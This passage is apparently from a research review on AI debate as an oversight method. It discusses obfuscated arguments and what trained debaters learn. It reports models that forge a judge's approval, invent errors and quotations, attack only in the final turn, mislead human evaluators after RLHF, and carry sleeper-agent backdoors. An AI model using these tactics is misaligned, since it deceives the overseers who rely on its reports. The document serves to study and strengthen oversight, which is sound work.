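On a harder subset of their pairs, Ebadian and colleagues found that models chose better between two plans when told that one contained a flaw, and better still when told the type of flaw. An honest debater facing an obfuscated argument already knows that the argument contains a flaw, because it knows the conclusion is false, but it still can't find the error.

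Longer arguments make the problem worse. In the surgery arguments, which averaged 11 sentences, o3-mini flagged 85% of the flawed sentences and 6% of the correct ones. If it kept those rates on a 1,024-step argument with one false step, it would raise about 60 mistaken objections and at most one correct one. The honest debater would have no good way to choose among the flagged steps.

Requiring a justification for every step wouldn't solve this either. In Barnes and Christiano's logic example, the dishonest debater asserts claims that have an even chance of being true. A judge using Saldivar and Slivinski's format should reject these for lack of support, but would also have to reject an honest argument if one of its steps rested on an expert's unexplained intuition. Saldivar and Slivinski also note that they didn't test their system against a model optimised to fool its judges.

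### The dataset that is still missing

*Benchmark Design and Evaluation*, part of the research agenda of the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), asks researchers to build a dataset of debate questions on which a dishonest system could successfully use obfuscated arguments. The agenda lists tests in which the judge can't see everything, such as the New York University story debates, as a separate problem, so better tests with hidden texts would not meet the request.

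Nobody appears to have published such a dataset as of December 2026, although several projects have come close. The science arguments in FindTheFlaws are difficult and deceptive, and Recchia and colleagues intended them partly for debate experiments, but each has an error that experts can point to. Carro and colleagues wrote 100 pairs of true and false statements about ten technologies, but they did not look for subjects where debaters would find it hard to locate the error.

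Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, tested prover-estimator debate, which was designed to remove the advantage of obfuscation. But they used reading-comprehension questions about long passages and assumed that anyone with basic reading skills could answer them easily. The opponent can check the passage, as in the earlier story debates, so these questions can't show whether the format works against obfuscation.

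Building the dataset by collecting supposedly flawed arguments and keeping those that strong critics fail to fault would also select arguments that have no flaw. In Ebadian and colleagues' study, human reviewers confirmed the flaw in 93% of the pairs they checked that at least two of the three strongest models had solved, but in only 66% of those that all three had failed.

A builder could avoid this by starting with questions that have a known answer, such as physics problems that an experiment can settle. An argument for the wrong answer must then contain an error, even if nobody can say where. Capable debaters who know the conclusion is false would still have to try to find the error. The dataset would also need sound arguments of similar length and difficulty, and regular retesting, because an error that one generation of models can't find may be easy for the next.

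## What do debaters trained to win actually do?

Models rewarded for convincing a judge have learned to quote more evidence and to point out real gaps in arguments. They have also learned to invent errors, write in capital letters and forge the judge's approval. Google DeepMind, New York University and several smaller groups have trained debaters, and none has reported a long argument with a flaw that neither side could locate. But these groups based their accounts of the debaters' behavior on selected transcripts and partly automated reviews, and none reported how often debaters located flaws.

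### Early training: better quotations and sneakier errors

In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) had two copies of Meta's Llama 3 8B argue about a short story. One copy always had to defend a wrong answer. The judge, a version of GPT-4 Turbo, couldn't read the story. During training, the model wrote two versions of each speech. The researchers used the judge's verdicts to estimate which version was more likely to win, and trained the model to be more likely to write that one.

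The model's win rate against other versions of itself rose from 31% to 67%, and the judge's accuracy rose by about four percentage points. The trained debaters quoted almost twice as many words from the story as before. A model trained to persuade the judge with no opponent quoted less, and 98% of the quoted material in its second speech was repeated from its first.

Refutation seems to have had little to do with the improvement. Judges were right 77% of the time in debates, and 75% of the time when they read speeches from advisers who argued for each answer without seeing the other side's arguments. They were as accurate in one-round debates, where nobody could reply, as in two-round debates. The judges were apparently comparing the evidence on each side.

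In one debate, a debater quoted a grandfather's boast about making a hundred million dollars as proof that his family was travelling to make money. The opponent replied that the boast was a personal grievance, not the family's aim. Both debaters were arguing about the same specific line, as in the earlier debates about stories. Arnesen and colleagues did not rule out that stronger models might learn to use obfuscated arguments.

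In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) trained models specifically to be wrong and convincing. They trained a small model, the verifier, to predict whether a solution was correct. They rewarded "helpful" provers for correct solutions that the verifier accepted and "sneaky" provers for incorrect solutions that fooled it. Over several rounds of this training, the verifier became harder to fool.

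They also asked people to check solutions under time pressure. As training went on, people became better at judging the helpful provers' solutions and worse at judging the sneaky ones. This is good evidence that reward can produce errors people are less likely to catch. It doesn't show whether a patient expert could have found those errors, and the game had no opponent assigned to look for them. The reward also required the sneaky provers to be wrong, whereas a debater who can choose its own answer may do better by being right.

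Kim and Lee (2026) point out in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* that provers trained to be easy to check are less accurate than models trained only to be correct. They propose training a separate "translator" to rewrite a fixed solver's solutions in a form that a weaker model can check. A translator might still struggle with the kind of reasoning in the physics trials, where an honest argument could grow to dozens of steps when written out for a layperson.

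### Critics that object to everything

In more recent experiments, one model proposes a solution without being assigned an answer, and another attacks it. In July 2026, a small research team published results from this kind of training, using a format they called propose-critique-decide. Alibaba's Qwen3-30B played both debaters on the harder problems from MATH, a collection of competition mathematics questions. The judge was either the same model or the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B. In the longer version, the proposer could reply to the critique, and the critic then had the last word.

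The proposer's accuracy rose in every run. With the weaker judge, debate did better than training with no critic and worse than training on the true answers, as the team had expected. With the stronger judge, the methods gave similar results, probably because that judge was already right almost every time.

Meanwhile, the critic learned to fool the judge. After about 50 training steps of the longer game, the weaker judge was rejecting many more correct solutions. The critic had learned to condemn every solution harshly, for example by insisting that it was incomplete and fell short of a proof. It had also learned to say at first that the solution appeared correct, then attack it in the final turn, when the proposer could no longer answer. The team called this the "back-stab" strategy. The stronger judge also began to reject more correct solutions, but the increase was slower and smaller.

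The proposer was able to keep improving while the judge got worse because training favours correct solutions as long as they receive more reward on average than incorrect ones. Suppose the judge accepts 20% of correct solutions and 5% of incorrect ones. A correct solution would then receive four times as much reward on average, although the judge would have a false alarm rate of 80% alongside its detection rate of 95%.

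The team blamed the rules of the game, which rewarded the critic only when the judge rejected a solution. The critic therefore had no incentive to be honest about a correct solution, and it also spoke last. The team suggested penalising the critic when the proposer could show that an objection was baseless, or having both players make their final statements at the same time. They didn't know whether such changes would make the game robust or whether subtler tricks would keep appearing.

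The evidence that debate improves accuracy is tentative, because the team ran each method only once and put more effort into the prompts for debate than into those for the comparison without a critic. The evidence for the critic's behaviour is stronger, since the behaviour appeared with both judges and Google DeepMind saw something similar.

### What a critic prevents, and what it learns

Kenton and colleagues used harder problems and stronger models. They trained a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash to play both roles, with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a fixed judge. Accuracy peaked at 77.3% when they trained on the true answers, 74.7% with debate and 72.6% with no critic. Debate closed about 45% of the gap between training with no critic and training on the true answers. With a critic, accuracy also stayed near its peak instead of falling as training continued. That stability matters because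 a developer without an answer key can't tell when to stop training.

When trained without a critic, the solver learned to add fake approval to its solutions, in remarks that seemed to come from the judge or a nonexistent critic. About 90% of solutions contained such remarks 30% of the way through training, and nearly all did by 60%. The judge's own assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

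One of the published examples is a puzzle about a boss who places nine numbered letters on a pile during the day, in order, while a secretary types whichever letter is on top. By lunchtime the secretary has typed letter 8, and the solver must work out how many typing orders are possible for the afternoon. The solver assumed that letter 9 always arrives after lunch and is typed next. This left only the choice of which of the first seven letters remained, which gave 128 possibilities. The judge accepted this answer after the solver added comments in which the critic found no flaws and the judge found the argument easy to follow.

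This error is easy to find. Letter 9 might have been typed before lunch, or it might arrive after the secretary has typed some of the others. If k of the first seven letters remain, there are k + 2 possibilities for letter 9, and adding these up over every possible set of remaining letters gives 704. The solver won with a simple mistake and forged praise, though a critic could have exposed the mistake in one sentence.

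When Kenton and colleagues added a critic, the solver stopped forging approval, but it still took shortcuts and sometimes declared a problem flawed. The critic learned to point out steps that the solver had skipped or failed to justify, but also to quibble over wording, such as whether a problem referred to real or complex numbers. The quibbles sometimes won a few of the judge's eight votes but rarely a majority.

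In one debate, the solver had to find the smallest possible value of an expression. It worked out a condition that any solution had to meet and assumed that a solution existed at the boundary. In fewer than 100 words, the critic objected that a certain equation has only one real root at that boundary, while the problem requires three positive ones. The judge checked this and rejected the answer. The critic had directed the judge to the step that was wrong, as the designers of debate hoped critics would.

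The critic was less helpful when the solution was correct. It often conceded early in training but rarely did later. One version of its instructions told it to confirm correct solutions and warned that misleading the judge would be a failure. Training with these instructions produced the same adversarial behaviour as training with instructions to attack.

Debaters bluffed more when the judge was weaker. In one set of runs, Kenton and colleagues turned off the judge's private reasoning and limited its responses to fewer than 50 words. The critic began making up quotations and falsely claiming that the solver had misread the question. When the solver could reply, it used bold text, capitals and accusations of its own. Even so, the judge's verdicts stayed more accurate with this reply than without it. The judge appeared to pay more attention to the mathematics, despite the worse rhetoric.

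In a separate post, Kenton and colleagues compare the critic to a lawyer who argues a case as forcefully as possible, regardless of the truth. They don't mind if the critic lies, as long as the solver learns to be right. They were still unhappy that the critic made many superficial appeals in capital letters and demanded that the judge rule against a "catastrophic" flaw. They had to limit its critiques to 150 words, which they acknowledge may prevent it from explaining subtle errors.

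In an experiment without a critic, they also tried to make solutions easier to check by having the solver write short, numbered steps. Accuracy peaked lower than with ordinary solutions and later fell more sharply. The researchers suspect that the format interfered with the solver's reasoning, but they did not examine in detail how these solutions fooled the judge. A closer look would be useful because an obfuscated argument also consists of small steps that each look right on their own.

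### Training away a deliberate error

Kenton and colleagues began one of the DeepMind experiments by telling a solver to work out the right answer privately, then write a convincing solution with a different answer. The solver was told to hide one subtle mistake, such as a wrong sign, and keep the rest rigorous. A red-teamer might receive much the same instruction.

At first the solver followed the instruction clumsily. It jumped to conclusions that its own calculations didn't support, and sometimes openly wrote that it was supposed to give a wrong answer. In one example, it gave 1,024 as the answer after showing that its method produced no solution for any case it had tried, and the judge rejected the answer.

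With further training, the solver stopped following the instruction. Its accuracy peaked at about the same level as a solver with ordinary instructions, and its solutions became indistinguishable from ordinary ones. The researchers think it was easier to win by solving the problem correctly than by disguising an error. The solver changed in this way with a critic and, until reward hacking began, without one.

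This is encouraging, but the test was mild. The solver was prompted to deceive but hadn't learned a habit of deception in earlier training. It could also solve many of the problems. On questions where the judge tends to reject the true answer, or where the solver can't find it, the solver would get less reward for honesty.

Critics instructed to mislead did not become honest in the same way. When the judge was weak, they kept claiming nonexistent arithmetic errors throughout training, and the judge kept accepting the claims. The difference probably comes from the rewards, since a solver can win by being right, but a critic facing a correct solution can win only by misleading the judge.

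### Choosing the best of many arguments

Training is expensive, so some researchers imitate it with best-of-N selection, which means generating many arguments and selecting the ones that do best with the judge. Arcadia Alignment, a research group that studies debate, used this method in mid-2026 with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the main debater and weaker open-weight models as judges. For each question, the debater wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique. This cost about $500 per question.

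The researchers then calculated what would happen if each side picked its best argument from a given number of attempts. They used 28 questions, which covered programming, visual puzzles and proofs in the formal language Lean. Without a critic, selecting the solutions the judge liked best lowered accuracy on the programming questions. Adding a critic removed this effect, and adding a rebuttal raised accuracy further. A rebuttal also helped on the visual puzzles but lowered accuracy on the Lean proofs.

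Making the critic stronger by selecting the most damaging critiques raised accuracy no more, within the margin of error, than using ordinary ones. A follow-up analysis found that averaging the judge's scores over several ordinary critiques helped a lot, while selecting the most damaging ones added little except on programming questions with a rebuttal.

These results seem to conflict with DeepMind's preliminary runs, in which a fixed critic did no better than no critic. Kenton and colleagues concluded that the critic has to train alongside the solver. Both could be right, because choosing among 50 solutions applies much less pressure than a long training run, which gives a solver time to learn to get past one particular critic. Arcadia Alignment acknowledges that its method can't show whether a trick learned on one question carries over to others, and that better critics might matter more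 under greater pressure. The DeepMind paper gives few details of its fixed-critic runs, so we can't settle the matter yet.

### Two programs that critics struggled to refute

Arcadia Alignment published critiques of two incorrect programs that show how close these debates came to obfuscation. The first program used a guessed formula for the average time a random walker takes to visit every point in a star-shaped network. The formula matched the question's one example but was wrong in general.

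In a weak critique, the critic tested the formula on three points in a row, with the walker starting in the middle, and calculated an average of six steps. The formula also gave six, so the critic found no error. In a strong critique, the critic tried the same case, calculated an average of four steps and declared the formula refuted. After reading the strong critique, the judge gave the program no chance of being correct.

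The true average is five. The first step always takes the walker to one end, and getting from there to the other end takes four more steps on average. The program therefore does fail on the case in the strong critique, but the critique's calculation was also wrong. A detection score would count this as a success, but a location score would depend on whether a critic gets credit for pointing to the right place with a faulty argument.

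The second program had to find the cheapest mix of two kinds of machine for a given amount of work. Its search method is reliable only if the cost falls to a single low point and then rises. Because nobody can buy part of a machine, the cost can rise and fall several times, and the search may discard the cheapest mix. Even the strongest critique contained no example of this happening. It correctly identified the search method as suspect, but included an admission that the program would handle the critique's examples correctly. For this question, selecting stronger critiques lowered accuracy.

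Of the published examples, this comes closest to a flaw that an honest debater knows about but can't demonstrate. The critic could still have demonstrated it by changing one number in the critique's first example. In that example, one kind of machine handles two units of work for a price of 3, the other handles three units for a price of 4, and the job is six units. If the job is changed to nine units, three machines of the second kind can do it for 12, but the program returns 13.

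The experimenters had also turned off the debaters' private reasoning to save money, so critics had to look for errors while writing their critiques. They often raised several false objections before reaching a real one, and by then the judge had good reason to distrust them. A critic that could test its objections in private would probably have done better on both programs.

### An attempt to train prover-estimator debaters

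Guan and Hou trained models to play prover-estimator debate, which, unlike the debates described so far, required the players to break a claim into subclaims and pursue one of them. The prover divides up the claim, and the estimator judges how likely each subclaim is to be true. Stronger models judged the final subclaims. The estimator learned from those verdicts to give more accurate probabilities, while the prover earned reward for finding wrong estimates and for reaching correct answers.

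The training largely failed. In the main runs, which used a one-billion-parameter model, the prover hardly changed and its average reward was usually negative. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%. Models with three and eight billion parameters did not improve steadily either. In a transcript from the three-billion-parameter model, the subclaims had little to do with the claims they were supposed to support, and the estimator gave nearly all of them about even odds.

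The results don't support the abstract's claim that the players learned to exploit weaknesses in the estimator. The prover barely changed, so it can't have learned much of a strategy. Guan and Hou's evidence also can't show whether the failure is structural, as they argue, or simply due to the size of the models, because the models were too weak to write coherent subclaims. The eight-billion-parameter run took four days for 120 rounds of training, so a proper test would need far more computing power.

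They acknowledge that they kept the debates shallow and did not measure obfuscation. We can conclude that small models don't easily learn this game, but not that the game would fail with capable ones.

### Could these debaters have learned to obfuscate?

The table compares the conditions in the five debate experiments.

| Experiment | Wrong answers assigned? | Limits on length or depth | Claims split into subclaims? |
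|---|---|---|---|
| Arnesen and colleagues | Yes, to one side | Two speeches per side | No |
| July 2026 study | No | 768 tokens per turn | No |
| Kenton and colleagues | Only in some runs | 50 to 150 words per critique or rebuttal | No |
| Arcadia Alignment | No | One to three paragraphs per critique or rebuttal | No |
| Guan and Hou | Sometimes | Shallow trees | Yes |

The July study's limit of 768 tokens, somewhat fewer than 600 words of English, left no room for a large argument. An argument with 1,024 leaves would need more than 10,000 words even if each leaf took only ten. Kenton and colleagues suggest that the team imposed this limit because the model had nearly mastered the problems and would otherwise have had little left to learn.

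The DeepMind solver had no such word limit, while its critic had at most 150 words, which should have helped a solver that wanted to bury an error in a long argument. But competition problems usually have fairly short solutions, so a capable critic can solve the problem itself and see where the two solutions diverge. Barnes and Christiano were worried about cases in which the honest debater knows that a conclusion is false but has no other derivation to compare with the opponent's.

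Solvers who choose their own answers also have less reason to lie. The July team found that when both debaters proposed solutions, they often wrote essentially the same one, then either agreed or argued about trivial details. But a solver might accidentally write a long, wrong argument, and the critic might be unable to find the mistake. That would cause the same trouble in training as deliberate obfuscation. We can't tell how often this happened without a location rate.

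Debaters in training also tend to learn tricks that work on many questions before tricks that must be designed for each one. For example, a debater can add a forged endorsement to the end of any solution, but has to tailor a well-hidden error to the particular problem. Kenton and colleagues have some evidence for this. When they trained on only a fifth of their problems, skill at convincing the judge carried over to new problems better than skill at getting the right answer. They suggest this is because a judge has the same weaknesses whatever the question, whereas mathematical skills are more specific.

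A model also has to try a tactic before training can reinforce it. The July team ran 512 debates per training step, or about 51,000 over 100 steps. A tactic that the model used once in a million debates would have about a 5% chance of appearing in that run. Training can make a tactic more common by rewarding simpler versions of it along the way, but a simpler version of an obfuscated argument may not help a debater, because the critic can refute an argument with only a few steps and one error.

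The judges' weaknesses make the absence of obfuscated arguments less reassuring. As long as a critic can win with capital letters or a solver can win with forged praise, debaters have little incentive to learn anything subtler. Those tricks would work less well against better judges, and debaters might then learn to hide errors. Arcadia Alignment plans to look for games that reward players for splitting problems into simpler claims. Training capable models on such games would give them a real opportunity to obfuscate, since people first noticed the problem in a game of this kind.

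## Do crafted flaws resemble the flaws that training finds?

No published study has compared obfuscated arguments written by red-teamers with those produced by trained debaters, because no group has reported a trained debater that uses them. The nearest evidence comes from computer code, summaries, arithmetic and ordinary mathematical arguments. It suggests that deliberate flaws often differ from flaws that arise in other ways, and that being good at catching one kind only partly helps in catching the other.

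### Four tests of resemblance

Flawed arguments from red-teamers and trained debaters could be alike in some respects and different in others, so an experimenter who had both kinds could compare them in four ways.

1. Sorting: annotators who don't know where the arguments came from assign each flaw to a type, such as a false premise or a misused formula. The two sets resemble each other if the types appear in similar proportions.
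2. Transfer: researchers train a critic on one set and test it on the other. The sets resemble each other if the critic does about as well as it does on new arguments of the kind it trained on.
3. Classification: a model tries to tell which set an argument came from. The sets resemble each other if it does no better than guessing.
4. Location: honest opponents look for the wrong step in each argument. The sets resemble each other if the opponents succeed equally often.

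The transfer and location tests matter most for predicting detection, because they measure what a critic or opponent can do. Sorting flaws by type can be misleading, since a sign error in a three-line calculation is much easier to find than one in the fortieth line of a proof.

A classifier's failure to tell the two sets of arguments apart can be more informative than its success. It could succeed just because the trained debater wrote in capital letters, even if the debater's errors were no harder to find than a red-teamer's. But suppose the best possible classifier were right only 55% of the time on an equal mix of the two sets. The location rates could then differ by at most 10 percentage points, because a larger difference would allow a classifier to do better than 55%. In general, if the best possible accuracy is a, the location rates differ by at most 2a − 1. A real classifier may be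 less accurate than the best possible one, so its failure is weaker evidence than this formula suggests.

The location test needs a lot of arguments. If opponents found the flaw in 50 of 100 crafted arguments and 50 of 100 trained ones, the true rates could still differ by about 14 points. Both sets also have to cover the same questions, or a gap between the location rates might reflect the difficulty of the questions. Experimenters can assign a red-teamer a wrong answer to any question, but a trained debater that chooses its own answers will go wrong mostly on hard ones.

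The judge's verdict is a poor measure of whether an opponent located the flaw, because an opponent may recognise a wrong argument and still lose the debate. In a side experiment, Kenton and colleagues used the true answers to train a critic on a fixed set of solutions. The critic learned to classify solutions accurately as right or wrong when it was rewarded for doing so, but it improved only slowly when it was rewarded for convincing the judge of the correct verdict.

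### What kinds of flaws does each adversary produce?

A study from 2024 gives the most detailed account of how training changes a model's errors. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, distinguished misleading behaviour that emerges from ordinary training from misleading behaviour that researchers induce on purpose, with special prompts, data or rewards. This is close to the difference between a trained debater and a red-teamer. (RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, rewards a model for answers that people rate highly, usually by way of a program that imitates their ratings.)

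In "Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF", researchers trained one model to answer questions about long passages and another to write programs. They rewarded the second model for passing the two simplest tests of each problem, because they had found that people mostly check code with a few simple tests. They then asked people to judge the models' work from before and after training, with three minutes for each answer and ten for each program. People accepted 30% of the wrong programs written before training and 48% of those written after it. Their acceptance of wrong answers about the passages rose from 41% to 65% with one reward and from 47% to 70% with another. The models' accuracy hardly changed.

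Before training, the model's wrong programs typically failed the first test a person wrote, but after training they could pass all three to five of that person's tests. In one example, the trained model's program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the problem's full set of tests, while the earlier model's program passed 58.3% of the full set. The trained model also wrote more tangled code with fewer helper functions, so people had trouble following the logic and relied on their tests instead. The question-answering model learned to invent more convincing evidence and to argue more consistently for wrong answers.

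A red-teamer told to plant a subtle bug would probably change a line or two of a tidy program. The tangled programs are closer to obfuscation, because a reader can't easily isolate the faulty part. But no opponent searched them for errors, so we don't know how many errors a patient critic could have found. When Wen and colleagues rewarded a model for real correctness instead, it misled people far less often. This suggests that the misleading flaws came from weaknesses in the reward.

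Google DeepMind's debate experiments, run by Kenton and colleagues, allow a rough comparison of instructed and trained flaws in the same model. A solver told to give wrong answers began with clumsy errors such as unexplained leaps, whereas a solver with ordinary instructions and no critic learned to forge the judge's approval. A critic told to mislead a weak judge first made vague, pedantic complaints about the problem's wording and later claimed to find arithmetic errors that didn't exist. Annotators would probably classify the early and late tactics as different types, although unsupported shortcuts appear in both. The researchers described these tactics but didn't count most of them, so we can't compare proportions.

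Human red-teamers who draw on their experience of human mistakes may also never think of some of the errors a model would make. *Bugs in Large Language Models Generated Code*, a 2024 study, included a survey of programmers, who reported that most of the errors models make were unlike the ones people make. The two exceptions, misreading the task and missing an unusual case, were also harder to diagnose and fix. The study compared accidental errors, so it doesn't show what people do when they plant bugs on purpose.

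### Does skill at catching one kind carry over to the other?

Wen and colleagues also tested whether a detector of intended deception would work on their trained models. Researchers at Anthropic had built the original detector for a "sleeper agent", a model they had deliberately trained to write flawed programs whenever a trigger appeared in its instructions. The detector examines the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text. It scored 99.3% on the sleeper agent, meaning it would almost always rank a randomly chosen bad case above a good one. Wen and colleagues tried to improve the method, but even their best result from a range of settings was little better than chance on their own model's misleading programs.

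This is a clear reason not to test a detector only on deliberately induced deception. We can infer less from it about critics in a debate, who read the argument and not the model's internal computations. The sleeper agent had learned to switch into a special mode, and the detector may have recognised that mode, or even the trigger, rather than any flaw in the code. A model that has learned to write programs that pass easy tests may have no such mode, but its bugs could still look much like planted ones to someone reading the program.

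In *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025) come closer to the transfer test. They tried to teach small models to notice their own mistakes by training them on worked solutions to four-digit multiplications and small Sudoku puzzles. In a fifth of the solutions, they inserted one to four errors, each followed by an admission of the mistake and the correct step. They then tested the models on new inserted errors and on errors made by a copy trained only on correct solutions.

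For multiplication, the inserted errors closely matched the real ones. The researchers took 100 real errors from each model and generated 10,000 artificial errors at each point where one had occurred. At least 95% of the real errors appeared among the artificial ones, digit for digit. Yet Google's Gemma model recognised 83% of inserted errors and only 20% of real ones. The Qwen model recognised 100% of inserted errors and 78% of real ones, but corrected only 40% of the real ones. On Sudoku, Qwen recognised 94% of inserted errors but only 8% of real ones, though the researchers had not checked how closely the two kinds of Sudoku error matched.

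These multiplication errors would have scored well on the sorting test, but skill at catching them often failed to transfer to errors that models make on their own. Wu and colleagues attribute this to context. Their program inserted errors at random points, whereas a model tends to err at particular steps. A step that misleads a model while it is writing may also mislead it when it checks the work.

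That could be a serious problem for debate, because the solver and the critic are often copies of one model. A red-teamer might insert an error at a step the critic understands well, while the solver's own errors would cluster where both copies are weak. The evidence is limited, because the models had at most 1.5 billion parameters and were continuing a solution, not reviewing one as a critic would. A stronger critic with time to check each step might do much better.

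Skill at finding crafted flaws sometimes carries over to natural ones. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny et al., 2024) describes CriticGPT, a critic that OpenAI trained mainly on bugs that programmers had inserted into ChatGPT's code. On code where ChatGPT had made the errors, people preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones 63% of the time. CriticGPT also found more of these errors, with fewer spurious complaints, than a version of ChatGPT with a similar amount of training. But it did relatively better on inserted bugs, and it learned to leave out many types of error that were rare among them. A critic like this could score very well on crafted flaws while becoming less likely to mention the kinds that red-teamers seldom use.

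McAleese and colleagues also trained critics only on unmodified code, with no inserted bugs, and these critics did much worse on both inserted and natural bugs. They suspect that people rated critiques less consistently without a known bug to check them against. Crafted flaws can therefore be good training material even when they are unrepresentative of the flaws a critic will meet later.

An earlier OpenAI experiment tested transfer in the opposite direction, from ordinary flaws to deliberate ones. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, trained a model on human criticisms of model-written summaries. They then asked people to criticise three kinds of summary: one by a model, one by a person working honestly, and one by the same person trying to hide a flaw. People found the hidden flaw 27% of the time without help and 45% of the time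 when they could see eight criticisms from the model. Training on ordinary flaws thus helped with deliberate ones. Testing debate with crafted arguments requires transfer from deliberate flaws to ordinary ones, which this experiment didn't examine.

A critic trained on crafted flaws can also detect real ones by relying on a shortcut. *RXSynth* (2026), a collection of artificial Java bugs that make programs fail while running, tested whether models trained on such bugs could tell real faulty code from its repaired version. They could, but so could a rule based only on whether the repair made the code longer, which was right 84.7% of the time. On 36 real pairs where the repair added no length, two of the trained models, CodeBERT and CodeT5, fell to about chance. The much more capable GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were right on more than 94% of the same pairs. Training a debater against a critic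 that relied on length would reward it for adding a few harmless lines.

### Are crafted flaws easier or harder to find?

Crafted flaws can be at least as hard to find as natural ones. McAleese and colleagues asked contractors to insert subtle bugs and check that an AI critic missed each one in at least one of three attempts. This made the bugs harder to find for both the critics and the researchers. They call the distributions of inserted and natural bugs "quite different". The inserted bugs were more severe on average, and people wrote fuller critiques of code with natural bugs.

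However, their natural bugs were easy to find partly because the set included only errors that a person had already noticed and described clearly. In another experiment, they paired wrong solutions to hard programming problems with correct ones. Contractors had twenty minutes to pick the correct solution and couldn't run the code. An early version of the critic gave them no significant help, apparently because it couldn't spot the bugs. Natural errors can therefore be very hard to find when they come from problems near the limit of a model's ability.

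The same team trained classifiers to tell whether someone had tampered with a piece of code. Small models did poorly and larger ones did better. This isn't quite the classification test described above, because the untampered code was mostly supposed to be sound, so the classifiers weren't comparing two kinds of bug. But the results show how far classification and detection can diverge. In the tenth of cases where the largest classifier was most confidently wrong, critics still caught the inserted bug about 54% of the time.

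Saunders and colleagues come close to a location test, because the person who hid each flaw checked whether others had found it. Nobody had a similar record of the flaws in the ordinary summaries. People found something to criticise in 54% of the model's summaries without help and 78% with it, but any criticism counted, however minor. These figures can't be compared with the 27% and 45% for deliberate flaws, so the experiment doesn't show which kind was harder to find.

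Crafted flaws also vary a great deal. Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *What Proves You Wrong*, took 20 proposals for research experiments and damaged one part of each, such as the measurement meant to settle the question. Obvious damage lowered the judge's score for that part by an average of 1.7 to 2.0 points on a scale from 0 to 4, while more natural-looking damage lowered it by 0.56 to 0.81. The proposals and the judge were the same, so the difference came from how the researchers had written the flaws. An experimenter could therefore make crafted flaws look easier or harder to catch than trained ones by changing the instructions to the red-teamers.

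Dycke and Gurevych (2025), in *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers*, used a language model to break the reasoning in 133 papers, for example by turning a correlation into a causal claim. The changes had no significant effect on the reviews AI systems wrote. Dycke and Gurevych acknowledge that the distribution of their errors "likely differs from those in real papers". They argue that a system that fails their test will also fail on real papers, but that passing doesn't guarantee success on them.

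The first half of that argument assumes that real errors are at least as hard to notice as artificial ones. This is plausible for a causal claim that contradicts the paper's own results, but not true in general. The bugs OpenAI's contractors inserted were harder to find than the natural bugs in the same study. A critic could miss deliberately hidden flaws and still catch most of the cruder ones a trained debater uses.

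### Would facing the same judge lead to the same flaws?

One reason to expect resemblance is that red-teamers and trained debaters both succeed when the judge accepts a wrong answer, so both should come to favour flaws that the judge overlooks. The evidence partly supports this. OpenAI's contractors wrote subtler bugs when they could test their bugs against a critic, and Wen and colleagues' model learned to write programs that passed the sort of tests people use.

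Sharing a judge would lead red-teamers and training to the same flaws only if both had similar amounts of feedback and similar freedom to use it. The contractors compared each bug with about three critiques, whereas a short training run may include tens of thousands of debates. Experimenters also tend to restrict red-teamers. Someone told to hide one subtle mistake and keep everything else rigorous can't win by forging the judge's approval, even if that would work better.

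The way obfuscated arguments work gives a better reason to think crafted flaws resemble the ones training finds. Barnes and Christiano's recipe doesn't depend on a particular question, so a debater could in principle learn it in training and use it widely. If so, it might matter little to an opponent looking for the error whether a person or a trained debater made the argument. In their logic example, every leaf is equally likely to be the false one, whoever builds the tree, because the builder doesn't know where the error is and can't place it out of habit. But where a planted flaw goes depends on the builder's habits and skill.

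This gives us some reason to expect similar location rates for crafted and trained obfuscated arguments, but it depends on two uncertain assumptions. First, training has to find the recipe, and Barnes later doubted that the recipe works as generally as she had thought. Second, the choice of subclaims has to make little difference. A debater arguing in ordinary language has many subclaims to choose from, and some will be harder for a given opponent to assess. A red-teamer has to guess which ones, but a model trained against the same opponent thousands of times could learn them. Its arguments would then be harder to refute than the red-teamer's, even though both followed the same recipe.

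### Are people and instructed models good enough liars?

Barnes suspected that people are not naturally very good at obfuscation. They can hide small errors. Without help, readers in Saunders and colleagues' experiment missed the deliberate flaw 73% of the time, and OpenAI's contractors wrote bugs that experienced programmers often overlooked. But these writers had to hide one flaw in a short summary or program. An obfuscated argument may need hundreds of steps that all look reasonable. The physics trials produced only a few examples, and nobody has measured how well people can write such arguments.

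Models can write a thousand steps, but they may not deceive very skilfully when told to. The published accounts describe flaws cruder than the textbook fallacies people usually worry that models will copy. When Wu and colleagues briefly tried asking language models to insert realistic errors, the models often pointed out the mistake or made an implausible one. Kenton and colleagues' solver also made its deception obvious at first.

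Careful selection can overcome much of this clumsiness. In Ebadian and colleagues' study, a model wrote the altered research plans, and the researchers discarded the easy pairs, much as a red-teamer would discard failed attempts. Some of the remaining plans fooled even a leading model. Instructed models can therefore produce subtle local errors if someone filters the results. These experiments don't show whether they can produce a long argument whose error neither side can find.

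### Does training take the cheapest win?

The best-supported argument that crafted flaws don't resemble trained ones is that training rewards whatever wins most easily, which is rarely a carefully hidden error. Solvers and critics trained at Google DeepMind and elsewhere learned to bluff, forge approval and exploit the order of speeches. Wen and colleagues' question-answering model made up statistics. A test that used only subtle fallacies would have missed all of these tactics.

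This argument applies to the judges and rules in those experiments, and changing them can change which tactics are easy. Adding a critic was enough to stop Kenton and colleagues' solver from forging approval. A judge that ignored bluffing would remove another easy tactic, and debaters might then hide their errors more carefully. Crafted obfuscated arguments are probably a poor imitation of what today's debaters do, but they may be closer to what later debaters will do against stronger judges.

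Experimenters could also reduce the difference by giving red-teamers more freedom. If they could bluff, flatter the judge, write at any length and see the judge's verdict after every attempt, they would probably find many of the tactics that emerge in training. Their arguments would be less useful for studying obfuscation specifically, so a tester would need arguments written both with and without these freedoms.

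### How to make the comparison

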